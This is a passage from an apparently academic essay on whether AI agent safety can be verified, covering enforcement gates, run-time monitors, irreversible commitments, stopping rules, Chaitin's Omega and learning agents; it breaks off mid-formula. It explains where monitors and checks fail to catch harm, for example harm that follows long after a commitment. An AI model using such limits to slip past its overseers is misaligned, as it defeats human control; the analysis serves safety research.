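One option is to release only programs that satisfy a stricter, decidable condition. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) studies mechanisms that must accept or reject a program in finite time before it runs. By definition, such a mechanism can enforce exactly the decidable policies, where a policy is a condition that divides programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It can still prevent every violation of an undecidable policy if it also rejects some acceptable programs. For the policy "eventually terminates", for example, it could accept only programs that terminate within 100 steps, and would then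 reject those that terminate later.

Another approach is to build programs that are safe by construction. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest starting from a finite set of models proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Everything built from them also has the property, which gives an infinite set of approved systems. They also note that an ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes its computation. If its input is $L$ bits long, one can in principle check all $2^L$ inputs, although 100 bits give about $10^{30}$ of them.

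Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting systems to finite, halting configurations makes safety decidable for one configuration at a time, but doesn't give a guarantee over all finite configurations at once. He thinks a general AI system needs the wider guarantee because it may turn itself into any of them. This is a serious problem for an agent that rewrites itself, but not for the probe, because its program stays the same and the gate only has to check that one program.

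A third possibility is to choose a notion of safety that is confirmable. Suppose the agency counts a program as safe only if it eventually stops without having performed $H$, and the program receives no input during the flight. The gate can simulate the program on the ground and release the launch once the simulation has stopped harmlessly. This gate is sound and complete, yet no computable modulus exists for a verifier of this property, because the property is undecidable. The agency therefore cannot calculate in advance how long it may have to wait, though it can tell when the simulation has stopped. However, the gate never releases a program that would run harmlessly forever. Melo and colleagues similarly propose that AI systems should always reach a terminal state after finitely many steps. They warn that this guarantee can be lost when a language model that stops after every reply becomes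 part of an agent that calls it again and again without end. A check on single replies then no longer covers what the agent does, so they suggest a global step counter that forces the agent to stop.

We can also change the program instead of judging it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a rewriter that prevents a program from writing to the boot sector of a hard disk. Before each step of the program, the rewriter inserts a check that simulates the step for every possible input symbol and terminates the program if a forbidden write would follow. The rewritten program never makes such a write, and a program that never attempted one behaves as it did before. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter for AI models that are guaranteed to halt, in which a judge function inspects each output and replaces a bad one with an approved default.

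The space agency could install a check of this kind before launch and release only probes that have it. This gate would be sound, and every safe program would have a version that passes and does the same thing. The second proof still applies, since the gate refuses safe programs that lack the check, but the agency loses very little by refusing them.

The check works because $H$ is an action of the program itself, so the added code can recognise it and block it just before it happens. But if the probe releases microbes on a moon and they destroy an ecosystem a century later, the program takes no action at that point for the check to block.

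### Simulating the agent faster than it runs

The probe accepts no commands after launch, but many agents can be stopped while they run. This allows another exception to the argument, which assumed that an unsafe program would do its harm before anyone stopped it. A fast enough simulation can let someone stop the program before it does harm.

Suppose the agent is deterministic and the verifier simulates it $k$ times faster than it runs, starting at the same moment. If the agent would perform $H$ at time $T$, the simulation gets there at time $T/k$. With $k=10$, harm due after 1,000 seconds shows up after 100 seconds, which leaves 900 seconds to switch the agent off. If switching off takes $\delta$ seconds, it succeeds whenever

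$$\frac{T}{k}+\delta<T,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T>\frac{k\,\delta}{k-1}.$$

For $k=10$ and $\delta=9$, this covers all harm due after more than 10 seconds. The verifier can also cover the first 10 seconds by simulating them before the agent starts, which takes one second.

For a safe agent, the verdict is "safe" at every stage and never becomes final. This doesn't matter here, because at each moment the operators rely only on the claim that the agent won't perform $H$ during the next few seconds, and a finite simulation can decide that. They grant permission for a short stretch at a time, so the second proof, in which a single release covers the program's whole future, doesn't apply. The verifier needs only a small speed advantage over the agent, and if it has no faster computer, the operators can slow the agent down.

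The method requires the simulated agent to receive the same inputs as the real one. An agent that reads a camera will act on images that don't exist yet when the simulation needs them. Hamlen and colleagues represent this with an input tape that the enforcement mechanism can't read in advance. The mechanism can work out what the program would do next for each possible input symbol, and can repeat this for any finite number of inputs, but it can't determine which inputs will occur. With two possible symbols per reading, looking 30 readings ahead means following $2^{30}$ continuations, more than a billion. An operator who stops the agent whenever one of them contains $H$ will also stop agents whose actual inputs would not have led to harm.

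Whether an action is harmful often also depends on the environment. A perfect simulation of an email agent can show that the agent is about to send a certain message, but it can't show whether the message will start a bank run unless the simulation also includes the people who read it.

### Harm that comes after the commitment

Even a perfect simulation of the agent and its environment can detect harm too late if the decisive action comes long before the harm. Suppose the agent makes an irreversible commitment at time $c$, and the harm follows at time $T$. Switching the agent off after $c$ won't prevent the harm, so the simulation has to reach the harm by time $c$. If the simulation starts when the agent does and runs $k$ times as fast, it has covered the first $kc$ units of the agent's time by then, so it detects the harm in time only if $T\leq kc$.

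Suppose the simulation runs $k=10$ times faster than the agent and the commitment comes after one hour, when the simulation has covered ten hours. If the harm is due after eleven hours, the simulation reaches it at one hour and six minutes, which is six minutes too late. A simulation 20 times faster than the agent would have caught this harm, but would miss harm due after 21 hours.

No fixed amount of look-ahead is enough for all programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the general point with the "slow copy" of a program, which wastes $s$ steps and then does whatever the original does. A test that runs for only $s$ steps can give different results for the two programs, although they compute the same function. A program can defeat a gate that checks only $s$ steps past each commitment by wasting $s$ steps between the commitment and the harm.

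If someone can prove a computable bound $B$ on the number of steps between the commitment and any resulting harm, and the simulation includes everything relevant, the gate can hold the commitment while the simulation runs $B$ steps past it. Whether the commitment leads to harm is then decidable, and the gate can be both sound and complete.

Without such a bound, the gate can hold the commitment and keep simulating, but if the commitment is harmless, the simulation never reaches a point where the gate can release it. The claim "No harm ever follows from this commitment" can typically be refuted but not confirmed, so the second proof also applies to the commitment. A filter doesn't help, because there is nothing left to block after the commitment. Protection therefore requires permanently refusing some commitments that would have been harmless.

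This conclusion doesn't establish how many useful programs the gate would reject. It may reject only convoluted programs that nobody wanted to run, or it may reject most of the useful ones, depending on which proofs are available for the programs people write.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a standard way to describe what a finite stretch of behaviour can and can't show. In the 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, from *liveness properties*, which require that some "good thing" eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its now usual form. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. If $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, $\alpha$ is any finite sequence and $\beta$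 any infinite one, then

$$P\text{ is a safety property}\iff\text{for all }\sigma\notin P\text{ there is an }i\text{ such that for all }\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P,$$

$$P\text{ is a liveness property}\iff\text{for all }\alpha\text{ there is a }\beta\text{ such that }\alpha\beta\in P.$$

When an execution violates a safety property, the bad thing that the property rules out happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair the violation. Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing "irremediable", which is close to what irreversibility means for an action. Under a liveness property, no finite history is irremediable, because the good thing that the property requires may still happen.

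"Safety" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use. First-come-first-served is a safety property, because serving someone out of turn is a discrete event that nobody can undo. Termination is a liveness property. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the earlier example, "hands over its log at some point and never performs $H$", the first half is a liveness property and the second half is a safety property.

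The guarantee of a limiting verifier is a liveness property, because any finite history can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Suppose each history records both the verdicts and the agent's actions, and the verdicts must settle on "unsafe" if $H$ ever occurs and on "safe" otherwise. If $H$ has occurred, the remaining verdicts can all be "unsafe", and if it hasn't, the agent can avoid $H$ from then on while the verdicts are all "safe". One of Alpern and Schneider's examples of liveness has nearly the same form: if $A$ holds at the start, then $B$ eventually holds forever, and otherwise $B$ eventually never holds again.

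A liveness property can't guarantee any safety property except the trivial one that allows every execution. Suppose a safety property $P$ excludes at least one execution. Then some finite history $\alpha$ has no continuation in $P$. Any liveness property $L$ must contain a continuation of $\alpha$, and this execution satisfies $L$ but violates $P$. For the verifier, $\alpha$ can be a history in which the verdict is "safe", the gate opens and the agent performs $H$. The convergence guarantee allows this history because it only requires later verdicts to settle on "unsafe".

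A gate's soundness is a safety property, because nothing can repair a release followed by $H$. Its completeness is a liveness property, because a gate that has held an action for any finite time may still release it. A designer therefore needs something other than convergence to make the gate sound.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce while a program runs. His monitor observes each step that the program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would violate the policy. It has no information about future steps or about other ways the execution could have gone. From this description he derives three conditions:

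- The monitor must judge each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
- If it rejects a partial execution, it must reject every continuation too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't excuse a bad start in the hope of a good ending.
- It must reject any bad execution after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. In another example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Schneider adds that a policy stricter than the desired one also protects, but may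 rule out acceptable executions. In the extreme case it rules out all of them, like the gate that refuses everything.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property by terminating the program. One example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation is easy to recognise, but terminating the program can't prevent it, because time keeps passing. The monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is counted in the program's own steps instead of seconds. Harm that is already on its way after an irreversible commitment is like the passing seconds, because the monitor can observe it but can't stop it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, includes this difference in the theory by separating actions that the mechanism can control from those it can only observe, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy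 to be enforceable.

Later work added the condition that the monitor's test must be computable. Hamlen and colleagues show that the policies meeting all the conditions are then exactly the refutable ones. "Never performs $H$" is one of them, consistent with the earlier observation that a monitor can block $H$ at the last moment. But they also found that a policy can meet all the conditions even though no monitor prevents the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

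Their example is a service that lends a resource to programs it doesn't trust and can't take it back. A program may announce that it has finished with the resource, and the service can then lend it to someone else. The policy is that such announcements are always true, so that two programs never use the resource at once. There are two tests that a monitor could apply:

| | When the test rejects | Can a monitor run it? | Does it prevent double use? |
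|---|---|---|---|
| First test | At the announcement, if the program might use the resource again | No, this would solve the halting problem | It would |
| Second test | When the program tries to use the resource after the announcement | Yes | No, the service may already have lent it again |

Both tests define the same policy, because a program whose executions all pass one test also passes the other. The policy therefore counts as enforceable under the original conditions, even though the only workable test detects the violation too late. The announcement corresponds to the irreversible commitment. To protect the resource, the monitor would have to block some true announcements.

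Hamlen and colleagues therefore call a test *benevolent* if some algorithm can reject every bad partial execution of an unacceptable program without rejecting any partial execution of an acceptable one. Only the second test is benevolent. They say it is misleading to prove that a monitoring system can enforce every refutable policy, because for some of these policies the system lets the bad events happen.

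Some monitors can do more than terminate a program. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents that use software tools, discusses monitors that can also hold actions back and insert them later. Such a monitor could hold a customer's payment until the seller has delivered, which solves the seller problem because delivery can be confirmed. It couldn't enforce "no harm ever follows" this way, because no event would confirm it.

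The study lists irreversible external effects among four features of tool-using agents that strain the classical theory. Another is that a fallible judge may have to decide whether an action breaks the rules, such as whether a message contains personal information. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for agents based on language models, reports that current run-time monitors offer the best mix of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. This can be enough when the harm is immediate, as when an agent deletes a database. But a monitor has to judge an email before the agent sends it, even if the harm would come months later, and a short horizon covers only a small part of what may follow.

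## Acting on a provisional verdict: which stopping rules are justified

A practical reply to the argument is that certainty is unnecessary. Engineers put aircraft into service without proof that they will never fail, and they could likewise let an agent act once its "safe" verdict is reliable enough. They would then need a stopping rule to determine when to stop checking and act. The rule might let the agent act after the verdict has stayed the same for $n$ stages, after a fixed amount of checking, when the estimated risk is low, or when a structural test shows that nothing is left to learn.

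Counting unchanged verdicts and fixing a budget are both computable waiting rules, so for an undecidable property they must fail on some programs. They could still work well on the programs people actually run, depending on what else is known about those programs.

### Six rules for dismissing a teacher

Lu compared stopping rules in a setting simple enough to calculate every error rate exactly. A learner tries to find a hidden rule with the help of a teacher who always answers correctly. The learner has to decide when to dismiss the teacher, after which nobody corrects its answers. Dismissing the teacher is like acting on a provisional verdict, although nothing irreversible happens in the experiment.

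Each input is a list of $d$ features, each 0 or 1. The hidden rule selects some of the features, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected features are 1. The learner knows the form of the rule, but not which features it selects. A quarter of all possible inputs are common (they form a random subspace of dimension $d-2$). With probability $1-\rho$ an input comes from the common quarter, and with probability $\rho$ it comes from the full set, with all inputs equally likely.

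The six rules are as follows, where a label is one answer from the teacher:

- **Fixed $d$:** dismiss the teacher after $d$ labels.
- **Fixed $2d$:** dismiss the teacher after $2d$ labels.
- **Stable predictions:** after every $d/2$ labels, predict the answers for a pool of 128 unlabelled inputs. Dismiss the teacher when two comparisons in a row show no change.
- **Statistical test:** try the current solution on 252 fresh labelled inputs, and dismiss the teacher if it makes no errors. The learner can do this up to eight times.
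- **Rank on the stream:** wait until the labels that happen to arrive determine the answer to every possible input.
- **Supplied basis:** ask about $d$ inputs, known in advance, whose answers determine all the others.

If a rule hasn't led the learner to dismiss the teacher after $4d$ labels used for learning, the learner keeps the teacher. Lu ran 200 tasks for each combination of $\rho$ and $d$ (8, 12 and 16), for a total of 600 trials per value of $\rho$. The target was an error rate of at most 2%. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the learner dismissed the teacher and, in brackets, the percentage in which it did so with an error rate above 2%.

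| Rule | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.01$ | Mean labels at $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $d$ | 100 (37.33) | 100 (65.33) | 100 (12.83) | 12 |
| Fixed $2d$ | 100 (0.17) | 100 (33.83) | 100 (0) | 24 |
| Stable predictions | 100 (0.67) | 99.83 (32.17) | 100 (0.67) | 27 |
| Statistical test | 100 (0) | 88.00 (0) | 90.67 (0) | 1,033 |
| Rank on the stream | 100 (0) | 76.00 (0) | 4.83 (0) | 29 |
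| Supplied basis | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 12 |

At $\rho=0.1$, stable predictions led to a dismissal with excessive risk in 193 of 600 trials, or 32.17% (95% interval 28.55% to 36.01%). A solution can have only three error rates here: 0 if it is right everywhere, $\rho/2$ (5% at $\rho=0.1$) if it is right on all common inputs but not everywhere, and 50% if it fails on common inputs too. The mean error after a dismissal was 1.611%, which is the mean we would get if all 193 bad solutions had an error rate of exactly 5%. So each of them was right on every common input and wrong on two-thirds of the uncommon ones.

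The predictions were stable because the learner changes its solution only when a label contradicts it. At $\rho=0.1$, only 7.5% of inputs are uncommon. For $d=12$, the rule needs 12 labels in a row without a change, and about 39% of runs of 12 labels include no uncommon input. The predictions can therefore stay the same only because no informative label has arrived.

Stable predictions did much better at $\rho=1$, where the learner sees every kind of input often. They also did better at $\rho=0.01$, because a solution that is right only on the common inputs then has an error rate of 0.5%, which meets the target. The statistical test accepted such solutions too. Its accepted solutions at $\rho=0.01$ had a mean error of 0.335%, and since each had an error rate of either 0 or 0.5%, about two-thirds of them were still wrong on most uncommon inputs.

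A rule can therefore meet a 2% risk target and still be wrong on rare inputs, because the target is an average over all inputs. An average is a reasonable target if errors are independent and each does little harm. But a solution with a 0.5% error rate has a 99.3% chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 inputs, and one may be enough to cause lasting harm if it triggers an irreversible action. Rare inputs may also become common after deployment, and the test's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

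The statistical test's guarantee did hold. A solution with an error rate above 2% passes a check of 252 fresh inputs with probability at most $0.98^{252}$, or about 0.6%, so the chance that it passes any of eight checks is below 5%. Each trial used about 1,000 labels, most of them for validation, though Lu notes that a better statistical method could reuse those labels for learning. The test also requires a teacher who can say whether each answer is right, and nobody can do that for a verdict that may change a century from now.

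### A test that shows nothing is left to learn

The supplied basis needed only 12 labels on average and was never wrong. It used information about the whole family of possible rules, and a small example from Lu shows how. The features of a number $n$ are its three lowest binary digits, starting with the lowest. The hidden rule is "answer 1 if the first two of these digits differ". The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and all three answers also fit a different rule, "answer 1 if the third digit is 1":

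| Input | Digits, lowest first | First two differ | Third digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that believed the wrong rule after asking about 3 and 5 would still predict the answer for 6 correctly. That success carries no information, because the answer for 6 has to be the sum of the answers for 3 and 5. This follows from adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 position by position, with $1+1=0$, which gives the digits of 6. Asking about 1 instead rules out the wrong rule. The answers for 3, 5 and 1 together determine the hidden rule, and with it the correct answer for every natural number, since only the last three binary digits matter.

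Lu's Theorem 3.1 states this in general. Let $\phi(x)$ be the feature list of input $x$, let $V$ be the set of all sums of the feature lists queried so far (their *span*), and let $W$ be the span of all feature lists that occur. The answers so far determine the answer for $x$ exactly when $\phi(x)$ is in $V$. If it is, we add up the answers to the queries whose feature lists sum to $\phi(x)$. If it isn't, linear algebra shows that two rules fit all the answers so far but disagree on $x$. So the learner can safely dismiss the teacher exactly when $V=W$.

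The protocol tests this condition before every question:

1. If $V=W$, dismiss the teacher and use any rule that fits the answers.
2. Otherwise, let the learner propose a question, within a fixed number of computation steps.
3. If the proposed question would enlarge $V$, ask it. If not, or if no proposal arrives in time, ask a suitable question from the supplied basis.

Each question raises the dimension of $V$ by one, so the protocol stops after at most $r$ questions, where $r$ is the dimension of $W$. No deterministic learner can guarantee success with fewer, because there are $2^r$ different rules and $q$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ of them.

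A learner may have found the right rule before $V=W$, and may never change it again, but it can't yet verify this. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for learners that generate new sentences of an unknown language. It treats correctness, stability and certifiability as increasingly strict criteria, and defines for each the smallest number of selected examples that guarantees it.

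The protocol remains reliable even if the learner rewrites the procedure that proposes questions, because the test of $V=W$ doesn't depend on how a question was chosen. In a second experiment, Lu let this procedure change over six episodes and changed which inputs were common after the third. Lu measured the share of inputs whose answers were already determined, averaged over the course of questioning. For $d=12$ after the change in inputs, this share was 49.7% for the self-revising procedure and 9.4% for a frozen one. A simple procedure that always picked the question covering the most current sample inputs reached 53.2% with less computation. All three procedures asked exactly $d$ questions and ended with no errors.

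### Why code alone does not supply the structural information

The test requires knowing $W$, which is easy in the example because three binary digits have only eight possible combinations. But Lu's Proposition 4.1 shows that no algorithm can find the dimension of $W$ from arbitrary code for $\phi$, even with only one feature. Given a program $e$, let $\phi_e(n)$ be the halting verifier's verdict on $e$ at stage $n$. Then $W$ has dimension 1 if $e$ halts and dimension 0 if it doesn't, so finding the dimension would solve the halting problem.

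A finite list of candidate rules could replace linear features, but the learner would then need a *separating set*, a finite set of inputs such that any two candidates that agree on those inputs agree on all inputs. With such a set and $N$ candidates, Lu's protocol finds a correct rule after at most $N-1$ questions, because each question on which the remaining candidates disagree eliminates at least one.

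Proposition 4.2 shows that no algorithm can produce a separating set for every finite list of candidates, even if each list has only two. For a program $e$, one candidate can output 0 on every input, while the other outputs, on input $t$, the halting verifier's verdict on $e$ at stage $t$. If $e$ halts, a separating set must include a stage at which the verdict is already 1, so the set's largest element is at or after the settling time. An algorithm that produced separating sets for all programs would therefore give a computable modulus, which cannot exist.

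These results concern arbitrary code. If someone guarantees that no two candidates compute the same function, an algorithm can find a separating set by searching for a disagreement between each pair. A designer can also choose a family of rules whose span is known, just as a programmer can write a controller that is easy to prove safe. But the guarantee then depends on the design being right. The test can't detect a teacher who gives wrong answers, and if the learner changes its features, someone has to establish $W$ again.

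### A loss of one million against a gain of one

Without structural information, one can still estimate probabilities. Suppose that releasing a safe program gains one unit, releasing an unsafe one loses a million, and holding a program back gains and loses nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the program is unsafe, given the verdicts so far. Releasing it is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 > p\cdot 1{,}000{,}000,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}001}.$$

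The Bayesian reply is that the probability of error in a limiting verifier's "safe" verdict eventually falls below any positive threshold, such as one in a million, and stays there. Under any probability distribution over programs, the probability that a program's settling time is later than $t$ tends to zero as $t$ grows, because every program has a finite settling time. If safe programs have positive probability, the probability that a program with a current "safe" verdict is unsafe therefore also tends to zero.

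This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't identify the stage. To do that, we need to know how quickly the verifier finds unsafe programs. Suppose half of all programs are unsafe, the verdict starts at "safe", and $q(t)$ is the probability that an unsafe program is still undetected at stage $t$. By Bayes' rule $p=q(t)/(1+q(t))$, so release is worthwhile once $q(t)$ is below one in a million. Three possible forms of $q$ give almost the same value at stage 1,000 but very different waiting times:

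| $q(t)$ | Value at stage 1,000 | First stage at which release is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-t/100}$ | 0.00098 | 1,994 |
| $1/t$ | 0.00100 | 1,000,001 |
| $0.01/\log_2 t$ | 0.00100 | just after $2^{10{,}000}$ |

Records of earlier programs could help us choose between these three curves. But if nobody has watched a program for more than 1,000 stages, the records also fit a curve that follows $2^{-t/100}$ up to that point and then stays almost flat. The shape of the curve after stage 1,000 has to come from an assumption about the programs.

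Ordinary testing has a similar problem of scale. Lowering the error rate in Lu's statistical test from 2% to one in a million would require each check to pass about five million fresh labels without an error, instead of 252. The 5% chance of accepting a bad solution would also have to shrink, since it is far larger than one in a million.

### Late halting under a universal prior

If we know very little about where the programs come from, it may seem fairest to include all of them and give shorter ones more weight. To do this, we can run a universal machine, which can simulate every other machine, and toss a coin for each bit of the program it reads. The machine must be able to tell where a program ends from the program's own bits, so no halting program is the beginning of another. A halting program of $n$ bits then has probability $2^{-n}$. Ray Solomonoff based his theory of inductive inference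 on a distribution of this kind, often called a universal prior.

The probability that the machine halts is Chaitin's number $\Omega$. To approximate it, we run all programs of up to $t$ bits for $t$ steps each and add up the probabilities of those that halt, which gives $\Omega_t$. For example, if the programs that have halted so far have 2, 5 and 5 bits, then $\Omega_t=1/4+1/32+1/32=0.3125$. As $t$ grows, $\Omega_t$ never decreases and approaches $\Omega$. The difference $\Omega-\Omega_t$ is the probability of late halting, i.e. of a program that will halt but isn't yet included in the sum.

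No computable function $b$ that tends to zero satisfies $\Omega-\Omega_t\leq b(t)$ for every $t$. If one did, we could decide whether any $n$-bit program halts by finding a stage $t\geq n$ with $b(t)<2^{-n}$ and running the program for $t$ steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would, because halting later would make $\Omega-\Omega_t$ at least $2^{-n}$, which is more than $b(t)$. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

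So no algorithm can compute $\Omega$ to any desired accuracy, because we could then compute such a bound from the difference between $\Omega$ and $\Omega_t$. The sums $\Omega_t$ are therefore a *Specker sequence*, a computable, increasing and bounded sequence of fractions whose limit is not computable. Ernst Specker constructed the first one in 1949. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin writes of these approximations that "you can never know how close you are".

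To apply this to a gate, we again turn each program $p$ into an agent that runs $p$ and performs the harmful action if $p$ halts. If the agent hasn't done so by stage $t$, the probability that it is unsafe is

$$\frac{\Omega-\Omega_t}{1-\Omega_t}\;\geq\;\Omega-\Omega_t.$$

No computable bound on this risk can tend to zero, because such a bound would also be a bound on late halting. The Bayesian can be sure that the risk will fall below one in a million, but has no general method for computing a stage by which it will have fallen below a given level.

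The proof works for coin tosses and for any other distribution that gives each program $p$ a computable positive probability $w(p)$, because we can wait until the supposed bound is below $w(p)$. To get a computable bound that tends to zero, we have to exclude some programs or know something about their halting times.

Waiting longer also helps surprisingly little under the universal prior. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, surveys results on how slowly computable approximations approach $\Omega$. One of them implies that for every computable function $f$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for all $t$,

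$$\Omega-\Omega_{f(t)}\;\geq\;2^{-c}\,(\Omega-\Omega_t).$$

Waiting until stage $2^t$ instead of stage $t$ reduces the remaining risk by at most a fixed factor, however large $t$ is. For any program $p$ that halts after stage $t$, we can write another that runs $p$, counts its steps, and halts only after stage $2^t$. This takes only $c$ extra bits, so the new program has $2^{-c}$ times the probability of $p$. As *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* (2016) notes, the stage needed for a given accuracy eventually exceeds every computable function of that accuracy.

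For one fixed threshold, we would need only a little more information. The first 20 binary digits of $\Omega$ would be enough to find a stage at which late halting has a probability below one in a million, since $2^{-20}$ is slightly less than that. We would wait until $\Omega_t$ exceeded the number formed by these digits. But Chaitin proved that any formal system can determine only finitely many digits of $\Omega$. Barmpalias also describes a universal machine, constructed by Robert Solovay, for which the standard axioms of set theory can't determine a single digit of $\Omega$.

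A similar result holds if all programs of up to $n$ bits are equally likely. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) shows how long one must wait until at most $2^{n-k}$ of the programs that will halt are still running. The wait is roughly the longest running time of any halting program of $k$ bits, with a correction to $k$ that grows only logarithmically. This is a busy beaver function again, with programs measured in bits instead of states. The correction includes an unknown constant that depends on the machine, so the formula doesn't give a number for the waiting time at a threshold of one in a million.

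### Calude and Stay's computable time limit

Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Given a program length $N$ and a number $k$, they compute a time $T$ such that an $N$-bit program that hasn't halted by $T$ will eventually halt with probability less than $2^{-k}$. If this bound held for the share of programs that halt late, a gate could set $k=20$, wait until $T$ and release.

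It can't be true of that share, because we could then set $k=N$. At most $2^N$ programs are still running at time $T$, and less than $2^{-N}$ of them is less than one program. So no program would halt after $T$, and we would have solved the halting problem for programs of every length.

Calude and Stay avoid this contradiction by assigning probabilities to times as well as programs. They draw an $N$-bit program at random and, independently, draw a time from a computable distribution that they assume in advance. The probability in their theorem is the probability that the drawn time is $T$ or later. It is computable whatever the programs do, because the time distribution is computable.

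In the main example, the probability of drawing time $i$ falls at least as fast as $2^{-i}$, up to a constant factor. The time limit can then be any $T>k-\lfloor\log_2\Upsilon\rfloor$, where $\Upsilon$ is a computable number between 0 and 1. If $\Upsilon$ were 0.3, 23 steps would be enough for $k=20$. But a program that counts to a million before halting is still running after 23 steps, though it will certainly halt.

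We can instead read the distribution as a claim about when the programs in front of us actually halt. The theorem would then be useful to a gate, and the claim might be justified for programs from a well-understood source, such as jobs that a scheduler always ends within an hour. But it would be an empirical assumption about that source, which the proof does not support. *Renormalization and Computation II* (2009) extends some of Calude and Stay's results on time limits to every partial computable function, but we need the same assumption before we can use those results to predict how often a search will succeed late.

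Calude and Stay also justify their approach without postulating a distribution. The time at which an $N$-bit program halts always has a short description, "the time at which this program halts". Most large numbers have no short description, so late halting times are rare among all times. More exactly, if an $N$-bit program hasn't halted by time $2^{2N+2c+1}$, for some constant $c$, it can't halt at any time that is "algorithmically random", which roughly means that no description of the number is much shorter than the number written out.

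But this counts halting times rather than programs. There are only $2^N$ programs of $N$ bits, and each halts at most once, so their halting times must be rare among the natural numbers. Half of these programs could still halt at the same late time. For a gate, the share of programs that halt late matters, and the rarity of halting times doesn't limit that share.

The results differ mainly in what they draw at random:

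| Result | Drawn at random | Assumption about halting times | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | A program, by coin tosses | None | No computable bound that tends to zero covers late halting |
| Bienvenu and colleagues | A program of up to $n$ bits | None | Making late halting rare takes a busy beaver wait |
| Calude and Stay | A program and, independently, a time | Times follow a known computable distribution | A computable time limit makes a later time improbable |

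Calude and Stay call the choice of distribution "paramount" and warn that the choice of machine matters too, because one can design a universal machine that runs a chosen program in a single instruction or one that wastes an enormous number of steps on every program. They add that the time limit grows exponentially with program length and is too long to be practical for most interesting conjectures. On one natural machine, a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits, and one for the Riemann hypothesis takes 7,780.

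The choice of machine can even make the halting problem easy for most programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves this for Turing machines whose tape has a left end. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that most such machines soon fall off the end of the tape, which one can detect by running them. They say the corresponding question is open for a tape that is endless in both directions. A gate that classified almost all machines correctly in this way might still be useless, because most of them would be machines that fall off the tape, and nobody wants to release those.

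### A bound that holds at every stage

Another Bayesian approach avoids choosing a stage. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers an observer who has a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. If the true theory $i^*$ starts with probability $P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its updated probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, at any time. On that condition, the true probability of harm from an action $x_t$ satisfies, for all $t$,

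$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*,x_t)\;\leq\;\sup_i\frac{P(i\mid \text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid i,x_t)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The numerator is a theory's current probability multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory. The true theory is on the list, so the largest such product is at least as large as the true theory's, even if the observer doesn't know which theory is true. A gate could block an action whenever the right-hand side is too large, without anyone having to check whether the observer's beliefs have settled.

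To use the bound, we need to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability. Suppose that limit is one in a thousand, and we divide a total risk of one in a million equally between $\delta$ and the bound. The gate could then release an action only if every theory's product were below $2.5\times10^{-16}$. Under a universal prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down may start with a probability of only about $2^{-1000}$, so the gate would probably block almost everything. The bound also applies to one action at a time, so an agent that acts often needs a much smaller risk per action.

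## Learning agents whose guarantee of eventual optimality leads them into traps

So far, the guarantee of eventual correctness has applied to a verifier that judges someone else's program. Researchers prove similar guarantees about learning agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an unknown environment and receives a numerical reward after every action. A typical theorem states that the agent will act almost optimally in the long run but, as with a verifier, allows mistakes along the way. Because the agent learns by acting, meeting the guarantee in a dangerous environment can itself lead to irreversible harm.

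### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume very little about the environment. At each step $t$ the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The probabilities of these responses must be computable, but they may depend on the whole history, and the environment never restarts. The value of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) in an environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is a weighted average of future rewards,

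$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right],$$
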